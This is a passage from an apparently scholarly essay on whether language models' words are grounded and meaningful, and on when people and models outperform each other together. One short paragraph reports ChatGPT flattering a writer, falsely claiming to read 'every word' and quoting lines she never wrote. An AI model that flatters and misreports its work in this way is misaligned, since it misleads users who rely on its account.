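A model trained on text plausibly meets the first condition. People who write about horses have often seen them, so their writing carries information about horses, and the model's states carry information about the writing. Human knowledge can also depend on a long chain like this. For example, most of us know about quarks only from what others have written or told us.

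Predicting the next token may not meet the second condition, because pretraining rewards matching the text, whether or not the text is true. Suppose most people who write "Humans use only ten per cent of their" go on to write "brains". Although the sentence is false, pretraining then favours states that help to predict "brains", and it favours them because they carry information about what people write, not about brains.

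Later training can change this. If developers reward accurate answers, such as that people use the whole brain, they favour states that help the model give those answers. These states persist because they carry information about brains, so they acquire the function of tracking brains. The model can then be wrong about brains in the way that a frog can be wrong about food.

What a model's states track depends on what developers reward. Training on people's preferences may partly select for states that track what people like to hear. When a program scores the model's code by running it, a mistake won't be rewarded just because it is popular.

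Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest more tentatively that prediction alone is sometimes enough. The Othello model, for example, kept track of the board because this helped it to predict legal moves. Tracking the facts helps a model much less in predicting ordinary writing, since people can write false sentences much more easily than they can play illegal moves.

In a comment on the blog post, Wojciech Kryszak asks why the same theory wouldn't apply to a simple industrial controller, since engineers also choose its settings because they produce successful behaviour. Coelho Mollo and Millière could accept that it does, because they don't think having states about the world requires a mind. They could say that a controller represents temperature without understanding anything.

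*Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what referential grounding achieves if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding at least removes one reason for denying that models understand. If a model's states can be about horses, we can't deny that it understands horses on the grounds that its symbols are about nothing. We then have to judge its understanding by what it can explain and how well it handles new cases.

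### Whether models only borrow their meaning

In December 2025, Floridi, Jia and Tohmé argued in *A Categorical Analysis of Large Language Models* that models circumvent the grounding problem rather than solve it. People have already connected their words to the world by seeing, touching and talking about things. Models find patterns in those words, and people then interpret the results. On this account, a model learns that people say "Paris is the capital of France" without learning the fact itself.

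Floridi and colleagues also give a formal test of when a model's answer is reliable:

$$P_{\text{AI}}(h) \subseteq P_{\text{human}}(h)$$

Here *h* is a person's situation when she asks a question, including what she already knows. The left side is the set of claims she takes from the model's answer, and the right side is the set that an ideally well-informed person could draw from reliable sources. The symbol between them means that every claim on the left must also be on the right.

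Suppose Alice asks what plants need for photosynthesis. The reliable answer is light, carbon dioxide and water. A model that lists only light and carbon dioxide passes the test, because its answer is incomplete but contains nothing false. A model that adds soil fails, and Floridi and colleagues call this error a hallucination. They think models are bound to hallucinate sometimes, because models can't check their claims against the world.

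The test compares a model's output with what people could learn from reliable sources, not with the world itself. Suppose a model proves a new theorem. The theorem would be true, but it would count as a hallucination unless the ideal person could have worked it out from existing sources. Floridi and colleagues acknowledge that a hallucination in their sense can be true.

Their main argument doesn't depend on this test. They accept that some of a model's states may track features of the world, but say this depends entirely on people having grounded the words first, and that "inheritance is not possession". But someone who inherits a house usually possesses it. Similarly, none of us has met Napoleon, but we can think about him because other people wrote about him.

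Floridi and colleagues could answer that we have met some people and seen some battlefields, just as the dictionary reader has seen a horse. A model trained only on text has had no such experience. This difference shows how much models depend on us. But it doesn't show that their states can't be about anything, unless we also assume that a system needs some direct contact with the world before it can refer to things it knows only indirectly. Coelho Mollo and Millière reject that assumption.

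In *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (June 2026), Rhee takes a position between them. He argues that we shouldn't picture reference as a hook from one word to one thing. We can't look inside another speaker's mind to find the hook. We decide that she is referring to Paris because she can answer questions about it, distinguish Paris in France from Paris in Texas, accept corrections and recognise the topic when it comes up again. Rhee calls the whole pattern behind such abilities a "referential profile", which in people also includes memories, perceptions and feelings.

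Rhee thinks that people's dealings with the world leave traces in language and that training turns these traces into numerical relations inside a model. The model may then have a derivative kind of reference without understanding anything as a person does. Rhee also accepts that words can keep their reference as they pass through a community of speakers, but he wants to explain how a model uses what it inherits, for example to tell which Paris a question is about.

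His account adds what conceptual role lacked, a history that connects words to things. It also explains why reference can be patchy. A model might distinguish two cities called Paris but confuse two minor historians with the same surname. The account doesn't answer Searle's objection, though, because the Chinese room could show every public sign of a referential profile, and Searle would say that the profile exists only in how the people outside interpret the room.

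### What images, robots and tools change

Many leading models now take images as well as text, and some control robots or use tools. Floridi and colleagues think this changes little. They point out that an image file is also a representation, made by people with a camera. They discuss an experiment in which models learned to connect words with matching scenes or captions. When researchers disabled some of the attention mechanisms that made the connection, the models became worse at predicting the words. Floridi and colleagues think that even these mechanisms connect one representation with another, not with the world.

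This seems too strict, because our eyes also turn light into electrical signals, and the brain receives only those signals. If processing signals were enough to cut a system off from the world, we would be cut off too. Floridi and colleagues therefore need to explain what is special about human perception, and they appeal to its richness, our bodies and, above all, experience.

Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that adding images isn't enough, but for a different reason. A model that takes images may have learned to track only patterns of pixels, and a language model that sends commands to a robot gains nothing if what the robot did had no effect on its training. They care whether training selected the model's states for guiding successful behaviour. They are more interested in newer systems such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language and records of movement together.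 Such a system might keep a state that registers whether a cup is full, because that state helps the robot avoid spilling.

The same distinction applies to tools. An agent that looks up today's train times gets new information about the world, but its weights don't change, so the search doesn't give its states new functions. Floridi and colleagues would add that the search results are just more text. But developers can train an agent by letting it run code and rewarding it when the code works. Training may then favour a state that registers a missing file because the file really is missing, regardless of what anyone has written about it. This would be like letting the octopus build a coconut catapult and see how far it throws.

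Agents also make it less clear what has the meaning. Coelho Mollo and Millière ask whether it belongs to the model, a planning component or the whole loop of model, memory and tools. For example, an agent may keep a note of which files it has changed, and without that note the model has no record of the changes. The systems reply is therefore useful in practice, because a researcher who examined only the model could miss some of what the agent represents.

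### Why consciousness might not be enough

Krzanowski (2025), in *Consciousness, normativity, and intrinsic meaning in large language models*, argues that even a model with conscious experience might not grasp what its symbols mean. He imagines a person copying Egyptian hieroglyphs without knowing what they mean. The copier is conscious and draws the signs on purpose. An Egyptologist could read the result, but it means nothing to the copier. So consciousness and a goal aren't enough to make symbols meaningful to the person writing them.

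Krzanowski concludes that even a conscious model wouldn't automatically mean what it writes. It would also need beliefs that could be right or wrong for the model itself, and a commitment to getting them right. He doesn't claim to have refuted every function-based theory of meaning, or to know whether AI can be conscious.

His limited conclusion is correct, but Searle's story already supports it, because the man in the Chinese room is conscious too. The case also tells us little about what a conscious language model would be like, because the copier can't answer a question or correct a mistake in hieroglyphs, whereas a model can do both in English. Those who think consciousness matters usually say that understanding requires it, not that it is enough by itself.

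In *Understanding without Consciousness*, Sassoli de Bianchi and Sassoli de Bianchi (2026) distinguish the structure of meaning from conscious access to it, and argue that we shouldn't assume understanding must involve experience. If they and Krzanowski are both right, finding out whether a model is conscious wouldn't tell us whether it understands.

People who use models can also end up in the copier's position. The history student would if she handed in a paragraph on the Statute of Labourers that her tutor could understand but she couldn't.

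## The argument that words need a speaker's intention to mean anything

Someone who copies a paragraph she can't understand is at least copying words that another person meant. But when a language model writes a new sentence, perhaps nobody meant it. Some philosophers conclude that the sentence has no meaning, even if all its readers interpret it the same way.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025), in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, argue for this conclusion from two premises:

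1. An utterance has a meaning only if whoever produces it has the right kind of intention.
2. Language models don't have intentions of that kind.
3. So what language models produce is meaningless.

Searle asked whether anything inside the room understands Chinese. This argument is about the sentences that come out of the room, which could have meaning even if nothing inside understood them.

### Bats, boots and implicit intentions

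Suppose Sita says "A bat is stuck in the window" because she thinks she sees a small furry animal there. Everyone else sees that it is a cricket bat, so they assume she is talking about sports equipment. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that what Sita said is false. If so, "bat" meant the animal because that is what she intended, even though her listeners had good reason to interpret it differently.

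The meaning of many other words depends on the occasion. "Malik is quite tall" is true if Malik is a five-year-old of 130 cm and Sita is comparing him with other five-year-olds, but false if she is comparing him with people in general. "Sita saw Maya from a distance. She was wearing her red glasses" could be about Maya's appearance, or about the glasses Sita needs to see things far away. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think that if a model produced these sentences without any intentions, nothing would determine what the sentences meant.

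Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that every sentence needs a speaker's intention to mean anything, even one that seems clear when a model produces it, such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain". Their example is "There is something in the boot". In Britain "boot" can mean the back of a car, while in Canada it means something you wear. The sound has neither meaning by itself, so something must determine which community's conventions apply, and they think it is the speaker's intention. They extend this to every sentence because any string of letters could belong to countless possible languages. They don't think speakers can mean whatever they like, though. Sita can't use "boot" for part of a car in Toronto if she has no reason to think anyone will understand her.

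Few people think about conventions when they speak, and a small child couldn't. Hattiangadi and Schoubye therefore require only implicit intentions, which a speaker may be unable to describe. Sita has one concept for the kind of bat that is an animal and another for the kind that is a piece of equipment. If a thought containing the animal concept leads her to say "bat", she implicitly intends the animal. This makes the first premise more plausible but the second harder to defend, because a model might meet the requirement if it had an internal state that stood for the animal and led it to write "bat".

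### How a model handles an ambiguous word

Hattiangadi and Schoubye give four main reasons for thinking that models can't have such states.

The first is tokenisation. A common method starts with single characters and repeatedly merges sequences that often occur together. The resulting tokens need not be words or meaningful parts of words, so Hattiangadi and Schoubye think the model loses information about which units have meanings. But children face a similar problem, because speech reaches them as a continuous stream of sound. Stone and Stojnić point out in *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) that "I want a racket" can sound just like "I want to rack it". Listeners have to work out where the words are, and a model can do this too.

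Their second reason is that a model encodes "bat" as the same vector whether the word stands for an animal or a piece of equipment. This was true of some older systems. Grindrod (2024) explains in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that these systems gave "bank" one fixed vector for both rivers and money. In a transformer, it is true only of a token's initial vector, before attention adds information from the surrounding words.

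A simplified example shows how this separates the two meanings. Suppose each vector has only two numbers, the first for animals and the second for sport. "Bat" starts as (1, 1), "cave" is (2, 0) and "umpire" is (0, 2). If the model gives equal weight to "bat" and the most relevant word near it, the new vector for "bat" is

$$\text{near "cave":}\quad 0.5\,(1,1) + 0.5\,(2,0) = (1.5,\ 0.5)$$

$$\text{near "umpire":}\quad 0.5\,(1,1) + 0.5\,(0,2) = (0.5,\ 1.5)$$

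A real model uses far more numbers, learns how to weight the words and repeats the process through many layers. Training favours separating the meanings because this improves the model's predictions. For instance, words like "serve" are more likely to follow "racket" in the sporting sense, while words like "din" are more likely to follow it in the sense of noise. Stone and Stojnić cite studies which found that models generally separate the senses of a word.

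So the claim about vectors is wrong for current models. Hattiangadi and Schoubye could instead rely on another of their points, that a set of vectors is open to many interpretations. They make a similar point about the word "and". A model may follow the rule that "A and B" is true only when both parts are true, but an electrical circuit that switches on only when both its inputs are on has the same structure, and it isn't joining statements. This is a fair point about a single word, but it is less convincing for a whole vocabulary, because far fewer things share a structure that complicated. Either way, the grounding problem remains, and we can't settle it by looking at how models split up text.

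Their third reason is that training teaches models only to predict tokens, so a model could at most intend to predict the next one. They add that a transformer can't tell whether its vectors encode language or the brain activity of a fish. This is the redescription fallacy again, because the same design can process many kinds of data, but we can't infer from that what a network represents after it has trained on one of them.

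The last reason is that models choose tokens partly at random. If someone asks Sita how to get from Jackson Heights to New York University, she may phrase her answer in several ways, but they all describe the route she has in mind. A model may describe different routes on different occasions. This inconsistency is a better reason for doubt than the randomness itself, because engineers can turn the randomness off, and it would be strange if words gained a meaning when somebody changed a setting. If a model's answers to a question vary widely, it is hard to believe that any one thought lies behind them. However, this is a much stronger reason to doubt some of a model's answers than others.

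The second premise could still be true, since whether models have intentions is an open question. Stone and Stojnić give a better reason for accepting it. The philosopher Paul Grice held that a speaker who means something intends to affect her listener's mind, partly by getting the listener to recognise that intention. Developers train chatbots to produce text that people rate highly, which a chatbot can do without intending to communicate any particular idea. Stone and Stojnić therefore accept the second premise but reject the first.

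### When people say what they don't mean

In one of Stone and Stojnić's examples, a quiz contestant wants to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but by a slip of the tongue says "Rats belong to the family Felidae". She loses the point because what she said is false. She didn't intend to say "rats", but the word kept its usual meaning. In another example, a doctor accidentally sends a nurse a text meant for the doctor's child: "Don't forget the test at 4pm." If the nurse then tests a patient at four, she can fairly say that she followed the doctor's instructions, and it would be bizarre to tell her that the message had no meaning.

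Stone and Stojnić think that meaning depends on which word the speaker's brain selects, through fast and unconscious steps that sometimes go wrong. The selected word already has a meaning because of its history in the language. This also explains the judgement about Sita, who selected the word for the animal and so said something false. They argue that models select words too, by a different mechanism.

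Hattiangadi and Schoubye could reply that the contestant and the doctor intended to say something in English, and that this general intention was enough to give their words English meanings. A model may not have even this general intention. The examples therefore show that a speaker's words can have a meaning she didn't intend, but not that words can have a meaning when nobody intends anything.

Stone and Stojnić's comparison with a chess computer is more helpful. We count what the computer produces as chess moves, even though it doesn't intend to follow the rules, because its programmers designed it to act in line with them. Similarly, a chatbot's sentences could count as English because the chatbot selects English words and combines them as English speakers do.

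This works best for words with a settled meaning. Pronouns are harder, but Stone and Stojnić argue that linguistic rules also determine what pronouns refer to. One of their examples is "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her." People tend to think the speaker has used the wrong pronoun for Reagan, although "her" would fit Thatcher. The sentence still sounds wrong if the speaker explains that "her" was meant to refer to Thatcher, so a rule seems to be overriding the speaker's intention.

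The rules don't always give a single answer, however. They allow the red glasses to be on either Sita or Maya. If nothing else in the conversation settles which, a model's sentence about the glasses may have no definite meaning. But this would be a problem with only some of its sentences.

### Referring to someone you know nothing about

Names raise a further problem, because a model has never met the people it writes about. The philosopher Saul Kripke explained how speakers can refer to people they haven't met. Parents name a baby, others learn the name from them, and it passes from speaker to speaker. Someone at the end of this chain can refer to the person while knowing almost nothing about them.

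Mandelkern and Linzen (2023), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, apply this to language models. They imagine that Luke, who has never heard of the mathematician Giuseppe Peano, reads a very short article that says "In 1931, Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete." Kurt Gödel actually proved this. If Luke then texts a friend that Peano proved it, he says something false about Peano, so he has referred to Peano despite having hardly any other beliefs about him. Mandelkern and Linzen argue that a model could do the same, because the words in its training data come with a history of people using them to refer to things.

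Kripke added, though, that someone who learns a name must intend to use it for the same person that the speaker she heard it from did. If you hear the name "Napoleon" and give it to your pet aardvark, you are no longer talking about the emperor. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that any such intention must be very slight, perhaps no more than a general intention to belong to a community of speakers. They see no clear argument for or against models being able to have it.

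Hattiangadi and Schoubye object that a general intention isn't enough when many people share a name. They imagine a chatbot telling a man called Muhammad his credit score. If most uses of "Muhammad" in its training data referred to the boxer Muhammad Ali, they say, the name might refer to Ali. But they again assume that the model has only one vector for the name. A chatbot discussing a customer's account can use the rest of the conversation to distinguish him from the boxer.

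Two philosophers have tried to do without Kripke's condition. Millière and Buckner report that Steffen Koch thinks a model's design can replace the intention. Developers build models to continue the patterns in their training data, which keeps later uses of a name in line with earlier ones. Jessica Pepp goes further and says no intention is necessary. She points out that people can refer to things involuntarily and that children use names competently, and she argues that mechanically repeating a name can be enough to pass on its reference.

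*Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* argues against Koch that a model doesn't learn names from sentences as people do. It says the training data only provide information about sequences of words, and compares this to using philosophy books to count how often philosophers write "and". But that count discards nearly everything else in the books, while training keeps enough information to tell the singer Tom Jones from the novel of that name. The essay also relies partly on ChatGPT's description of how it works, which is weak evidence.

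Pepp's view seems the most plausible. Grindrod notes that Kripke introduced his condition to deal with cases where people give an old name to something new. Someone who names her aardvark "Napoleon" breaks the chain because she decides to use the name differently. If nobody makes such a decision, it is natural to think the name keeps its old reference.

Another reason to think that names in a chatbot's answers can refer to people is that students can learn a name there and use it to ask about the person. Suppose a student has seen Peano's name only in a chatbot's answer and asks her tutor who he was. She is surely asking about Peano. If the chatbot's "Peano" referred to nobody, it is unclear how her question could be about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye might say that she defers to mathematicians in general, but she need not know that Peano was a mathematician.

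Luke's example also shows that someone can refer to a thing while knowing very little about it. He refers to Peano without understanding the proof or knowing who discovered it, and the history student can refer to the Statute of Labourers when she knows only its name. So even if a model's words refer, that doesn't show that the model understands them.

### Libraries that invent names

The psychologist Alison Gopnik describes language models as a "cultural technology", like a library or a printing press, which passes on what people already know. Lederman and Mahowald (2024) develop this idea in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* They point out that a photocopy of a biography of Shakespeare still refers to him, even if the page blew into a faulty copier. The copier has no intentions, but its copies get their meaning from the original.

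Models also write sentences that nobody has written before. Lederman and Mahowald begin with a program that picks words at random from a collection of texts. Each word keeps its meaning, but if the program produces "Shakespeare was born in 1564", they consider the whole sentence an accident, like sand blown by the wind into the shape of letters. A second program replaces the names in a real sentence. If it produces "Plato was born in 1564", the result is false but meaningful, because the program preserves the structure that holds the words together.

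They think that language models preserve something similar, which they call intelligibility. Text is intelligible if a person could understand it by following the conventions of the language. Whether a model produces intelligible text or gibberish depends on which of the two it was trained on.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply by imagining a language with the same grammar as English but completely different meanings. If its speakers produced text with the same statistics as ours, a model would learn the same weights from it. They conclude that models respond to statistics and not to intelligibility. But people write about what happens to them, so what their words mean affects the statistics of their text. If "rain" meant cheese, few people would write that they had forgotten their umbrella and got soaked in the rain. And even if the weights were the same, the words could still differ in meaning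 because of their different histories, as "water" does on the two planets in Putnam's thought experiment.

Names that a model invents are a further problem for the library comparison. Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 to choose a historical figure, make up a new name for them and give true facts about them. It wrote about "Marion Starlight", who played a critical role in the French Revolution, joined the Committee of Public Safety and died in the reaction that followed the Terror. This seems to be Robespierre. But nobody had called him Marion Starlight, so the name can't have inherited its reference from the training data. In another example, a model draws a new picture with keyboard characters and names its parts, which didn't exist until it drew them.

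Perhaps people's intentions give these names their reference in some other way. Lederman and Mahowald consider four groups who might provide them:

- **People who rate answers during training.** Models without this training can also produce text that seems meaningful.
- **The model's makers.** Two teams could build identical models, one for measuring how probable sentences are and one for chatting. It would be odd if only the second produced meaningful text. (This also counts against *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, which concludes that ChatGPT's words get their meaning from its designers' intentions.)
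- **Whoever writes the prompt.** A program that generates random prompts might produce the same request by chance, and the answer would seem to refer to Robespierre just as well.
- **Readers.** Suppose a species of frog evolved to make a sound like "rain" only on nights before it rained. We could learn about the weather from the frogs, but they wouldn't be speaking English.

Lederman and Mahowald say that the problem disappears if models have beliefs and intentions. They consider a view close to Dennett's, on which GPT-4 may have intended to refer to Robespierre. Pepp suggests, more modestly, that a model might be able to have a particular thing in mind without full beliefs or intentions about it.

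Stone and Stojnić think that no intention is needed here either. They imagine a friend who plays the same game and wants to describe the politician Paul Barras, but muddles his history so that everything she says fits Robespierre. They think her description is about Robespierre. This is less convincing than their other examples. If she told us afterwards that she had been thinking of Barras, many of us would say she had got her facts about him wrong. Similarly, Luke is still talking about Peano even though his only substantial claim about Peano fits Gödel.

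So invented names may well need an intention, or something like one, to mean anything. But most of the words a student reads from a chatbot are old, and the library comparison can explain how those have meaning.

### Words that keep doing their job

Grindrod offers another explanation, based on the philosopher Ruth Millikan's theory of language. Coelho Mollo and Millière used a theory of this type to ask what a model's internal states are about, but Grindrod applies it directly to words. People keep using a word in a certain way because its effect helps both speakers and listeners. Millikan calls this effect the word's "stabilising function". For instance, people keep shouting "Fire!" because those who hear it get out of the building. The word has this function even when somebody shouts it by mistake or nobody hears.

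On this theory, a word has its meaning on a particular occasion if its function helps explain why it has appeared again. If an ant happens to trace "Fire!" in the sand, the word's function doesn't help explain why it appeared. Grindrod thinks the function does help explain what a language model writes, because training makes the model sensitive to the reasons people have for using a word. A program that predicts each word from only the previous one is probably too crude to be sensitive to those reasons.

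Grindrod accepts that the explanation works differently for people. Someone who shouts "Fire!" usually wants others to escape, whereas a model produces the word because it has analysed a vast number of past uses. He also thinks more work is needed on words such as "that", which people often explain by pointing.

Grindrod borrows a distinction from the philosopher Gareth Evans between producers and consumers of a name. Producers deal directly with the person or thing named and can add new information about it. Consumers rely on what producers have passed on. We are all consumers of the name "Aristotle", but we can still use it to talk about him. Grindrod thinks that language models are consumers of every name they use. This explains how their words can refer while depending on people who have dealt with the world directly.

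### Learning from a chatbot and learning from a person

Hattiangadi and Schoubye accept that people can gain true beliefs, and even knowledge, from chatbots. They say we do this by giving the output an "ersatz meaning", pretending that a competent speaker produced it. If you ask whether any mammals can fly and the answer is "Yes, a bat is a mammal and it has the ability to fly," you assume that "bat" stands for the animal, because otherwise the answer would be irrelevant and false. They use ChatGPT this way in their own paper to find the average height of a five-year-old boy.

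But they deny that this knowledge comes from testimony, the philosophers' term for being told something, because they think a model doesn't assert anything. They leave open how we do gain the knowledge. Stone and Stojnić think the words have a real meaning but don't claim that the chatbot itself means what it writes. So a student could accept either view of the words and still doubt that anyone has told her anything.

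When a tutor tells a student that the plague killed at least a third of Europe's people, he vouches for the claim and owes her a correction if he is wrong. Fenoglio (2026), in *Asymmetric Communication*, argues that only the human in a conversation with a model has obligations of this kind. The user has to decide whether an answer is correct, and people are responsible for what they do with it. Fenoglio thinks making models more capable won't change this by itself.

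The student should therefore treat a chatbot's answer more like a barometer reading than like her tutor's word. She needs some reason to think the chatbot is reliable on the subject, because nobody at the company that built it chose or checked the answer for her. In practice, an anonymous web page may not be much better. Somebody meant what is written there, but the student can't find out who or ask them to defend it.

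Reading a chatbot in the way Hattiangadi and Schoubye recommend also has a risk for learners. They recommend choosing the interpretation that we can expect to benefit us most, which will often be one that makes the answer true. Suppose a chatbot writes that land became more expensive after the plague. The history student knows that wages rose, so she might take this to mean that land became more expensive to farm. She won't notice the mistake about rents because she has read it as a sensible remark about wages. If her tutor had said it, she could have asked what he meant, and he might have realised that he was wrong.

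It is safer to give the words their ordinary meaning and then check whether they are true. Stone and Stojnić describe how the writer Amanda Guinzburg did this in 2025, when she asked ChatGPT to help her choose essays to send to a literary agent. It praised her work and claimed to be reading "every word", but it quoted lines she hadn't written. She discovered this by comparing its claims with her essays.

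How much the lack of a speaker matters depends on what the student is trying to learn. A student who gets the plague's death toll from a chatbot has to rely on that figure or find a better source. But if the chatbot's output includes an argument that land becomes cheaper to rent when there are fewer people to farm it, she can think the argument through for herself, and it is equally good whether or not anyone meant anything by it.

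## Complementarity: when a person and a model do better together

A student who thinks through a chatbot's argument about rents may find a mistake in it, and the chatbot may find one in hers. People who recommend dividing intellectual work between people and models usually hope for something like this. Researchers call it complementarity when the person and the model together do better than either would alone.

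If L stands for the errors each makes on a set of questions, the condition is

$$L_{\text{together}} < \min(L_{\text{person}},\ L_{\text{model}})$$

*Epistemology gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) treats complementarity as a yes-or-no property of a particular task and set of examples. A doctor and a model might therefore be complementary at reading X-rays but not at choosing drugs.

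It is harder to achieve complementarity than to improve a person's performance. In *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomised trial with 70 clinicians, those who used ordinary resources scored 75% on a set of diagnostic problems. Those who worked with a customised GPT system scored 85% if the AI gave its opinion first and 82% if they gave theirs first. The system clearly helped them, but it scored 90% alone. Although its lead over the pairs wasn't statistically significant, the trial provides no evidence that the pairs did better than the AI.

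Dividing a task is a way of working that may or may not produce complementarity. The history student and her chatbot divided up the essay on the Black Death, but nobody knows whether the result was better than what either would have written alone.

### Knowing which answer to trust

Suppose a person answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 70 right, while a model gets 80 right. If they make their mistakes independently, both are right on 56 questions (0.7 × 0.8 × 100), only the model is right on 24, only the person is right on 14, and both are wrong on 6. They therefore disagree on 38 questions (24 + 14). Someone who picked the right answer every time they disagreed would score 56 + 38 = 94.

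To beat the model's score of 80, the pair must settle more than 24 of the 38 disagreements (63%) correctly. Always siding with the model settles exactly 24 correctly and gives a score of 80. Tossing a coin would settle about 19 correctly and give a score of about 75, which is worse than using the model alone.

In practice, people and models often find the same questions hard. Suppose both are right on 65 questions, only the person is right on 5, and only the model is right on 15. Their separate scores are still 70 and 80, but a pair that always chose the better answer would now score only 85. To beat the model alone, the pair has to choose correctly on more than 15 of the 20 questions that only one of them gets right, which is more than 75%.

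To do better together, a person and a model with different abilities therefore also need a way to decide when to trust which answer. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (Campagner, Cabitza and Crupi, 2026) proves a general version of this. If the pair never changes an answer on which both agree, and the model is the more accurate of the two, the pair beats the model only if the person's overrides are right more often than wrong. In the first example, a person who overrides the model ten times and is right six times gains six points and loses four, so the pair scores 82.

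Being right in more than half of one's overrides may sound easier than settling 63% of disagreements, but the two conditions are equivalent. Both become harder to meet as the model improves. If the person is right with probability *p* and the model with probability *m*, and their errors are independent, the share of disagreements they must settle correctly is more than

$$\frac{m(1-p)}{m(1-p) + p(1-m)}$$

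For a person who gets 70% right, this gives the following figures per 1,000 questions:

| Model's accuracy | Disagreements | Person is right | Model is right | Share to settle correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 380 | 140 | 240 | over 63% |
| 90% | 340 | 70 | 270 | over 79% |
| 95% | 320 | 35 | 285 | over 89% |
| 99% | 304 | 7 | 297 | over 97% |

The person and the best of these models disagree on 304 questions, and she has to find the seven on which she is right. If she overrides the model on 15 questions, including all seven, the pair still does slightly worse than the model alone.

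### Experiments up to 2023

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Most of the experiments tested older kinds of AI, such as image classifiers. The paper measured differences with Hedges' g, which expresses a gap in standard deviations so that results from different tests can be compared.

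People with AI did much better than people alone (g = 0.64), but slightly worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). On average, then, AI helped people, but there was no complementarity. Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation of its answer made no significant difference.

The result depended heavily on whether the person or the AI was more accurate alone. When people were more accurate, the pair did better than either alone (g = 0.46), but when the AI was more accurate, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with two tasks from the same research team. In classifying pictures of birds, people got 81% right, the AI 73% and the pair 90%. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people got 55% right, the AI 73% and the pair 69%.

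Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at knowing when to trust the AI. That may be true, but part of the pattern could arise without it. The AI improved people's scores by 14 points on the hotel reviews and by only 9 on the birds. The hotel improvement did not count as complementarity because people had started so far behind the AI. People made the final decision in over 95% of the systems, so a pair's score probably tended to stay near the person's own.

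The type of task mattered too. Pairs underperformed when they had to choose from fixed options (g = −0.27) but did better on open-ended work such as writing (g = 0.19). The gain on open-ended work rests on only 34 results and could be due to chance, although the difference between the two types of task was statistically significant. Only three of the experiments assigned people and AI separate parts of a task in advance, as advocates of a division of labour recommend.

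### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Generative AI has not changed the average result much. *AutoAnalysis* (2026) describes a system of AI agents that keeps finding new studies and updating a combined estimate. Its studies hardly overlap with those of Vaccaro and colleagues, but the pattern is the same. On average, a person and an AI working together did better than the person alone, but worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Dividing up the work was associated with better results.

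Researchers have nevertheless achieved complementarity in some cases. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, had people and an AI system check 1,918 sentences from a chatbot for factual errors. Individual people were right 75.1% of the time and the AI 87.7%. The researchers then accepted the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and otherwise used the majority verdict of several people. This raised accuracy to 89.3%. When people could see the web evidence the AI found, accuracy rose to 91.3%.

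The method worked because the AI tended to be less confident when it was wrong. On the 280 sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower, it got 60.5% right, while the majority answer from people was right 71.3% of the time. Jain and colleagues chose 62% partly because it gave one of the best scores on these same sentences, which makes the result look slightly better than it should, but the method also beat the AI alone at a range of other cut-offs.

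Seeing the AI's search results and quotations helped people when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. People who also saw its reasoning and verdict did worse than unaided people on the sentences it got wrong.

Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, tried similar methods on 3,957 harder questions, such as whether an AI agent's plan was unsafe. Groups of three people got 62.5% right and Anthropic's Sonnet model got 65.3%. They made different mistakes, so always picking the right answer when either had it would have given 78%. But across 260 combinations of models, questions and ways of measuring confidence, the best method of choosing between the people's answer and the model's scored on average 0.3 points below the better of the two. One likely reason is that confidence was a weaker guide to correctness here. Given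 one right and one wrong answer from Sonnet, its stated confidence would be higher for the right one only about 73% of the time.

Shi and colleagues also found that assistance could make people less independent. Without help, groups were right on 36.7% of the questions that Sonnet got wrong. When they could see three possible answers from the model, with reasons, this fell to 20.6%. Their overall accuracy hardly changed, because they did better on the questions that Sonnet got right.

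People can also trust AI too little. Campagner and colleagues looked at seven studies in which doctors made a diagnosis, saw the AI's, and then made a final decision. The final decisions were better than both the doctors' initial diagnoses and the AI's in only three studies. In the other four, the AI was better than the doctors, and Campagner and colleagues attribute these results to a "dominance trap", in which a strong AI discourages people from correcting it.

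Their own counts suggest instead that the doctors overrode the AI often enough, but on the wrong occasions. When radiologists reading knee scans disagreed with the AI, they kept their first diagnosis in 440 of 507 cases, and were right in only 202 of those. They abandoned a correct diagnosis for a wrong one 21 times. When the AI was right and they were wrong, they rejected its advice 238 times and accepted it 46 times. In the other three failures, too, doctors rejected correct advice more often than they accepted it.

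In all of these studies, the person mostly judges a finished answer. A conversation could do more, because two partners who would each be wrong alone may work out the right answer together. *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (Riedl and Weidmann, 2026) found some evidence of this in data from 667 people answering multiple-choice questions in maths, physics and moral reasoning. People alone got 55.5% right, GPT-4o alone got 71%, and people who could talk to GPT-4o did better than either. On questions that both partners would probably have got wrong alone, pairs scored 4.6 points higher than they would have by following whichever partner was more accurate on that question. In a separate dataset, people who received AI advice but couldn't reply did worse than unaided people on every question the AI got wrong.

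The people who solved problems best alone did not always do best with AI. The correlation between the two abilities was only 0.34, where 1 would mean that one perfectly predicted the other. People whose prompts took account of what the AI was likely to know got better answers from it. Riedl and Weidmann connect this with theory of mind, the ability to work out what others know and want, though they admit that they can't show it caused the improvement. A well-written prompt may get a good answer whether or not its writer was thinking about what the AI knew. GPT-4o is also an old model by now, and a current one would probably make fewer mistakes for people to correct.

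### Dividing the work in hospitals and laboratories

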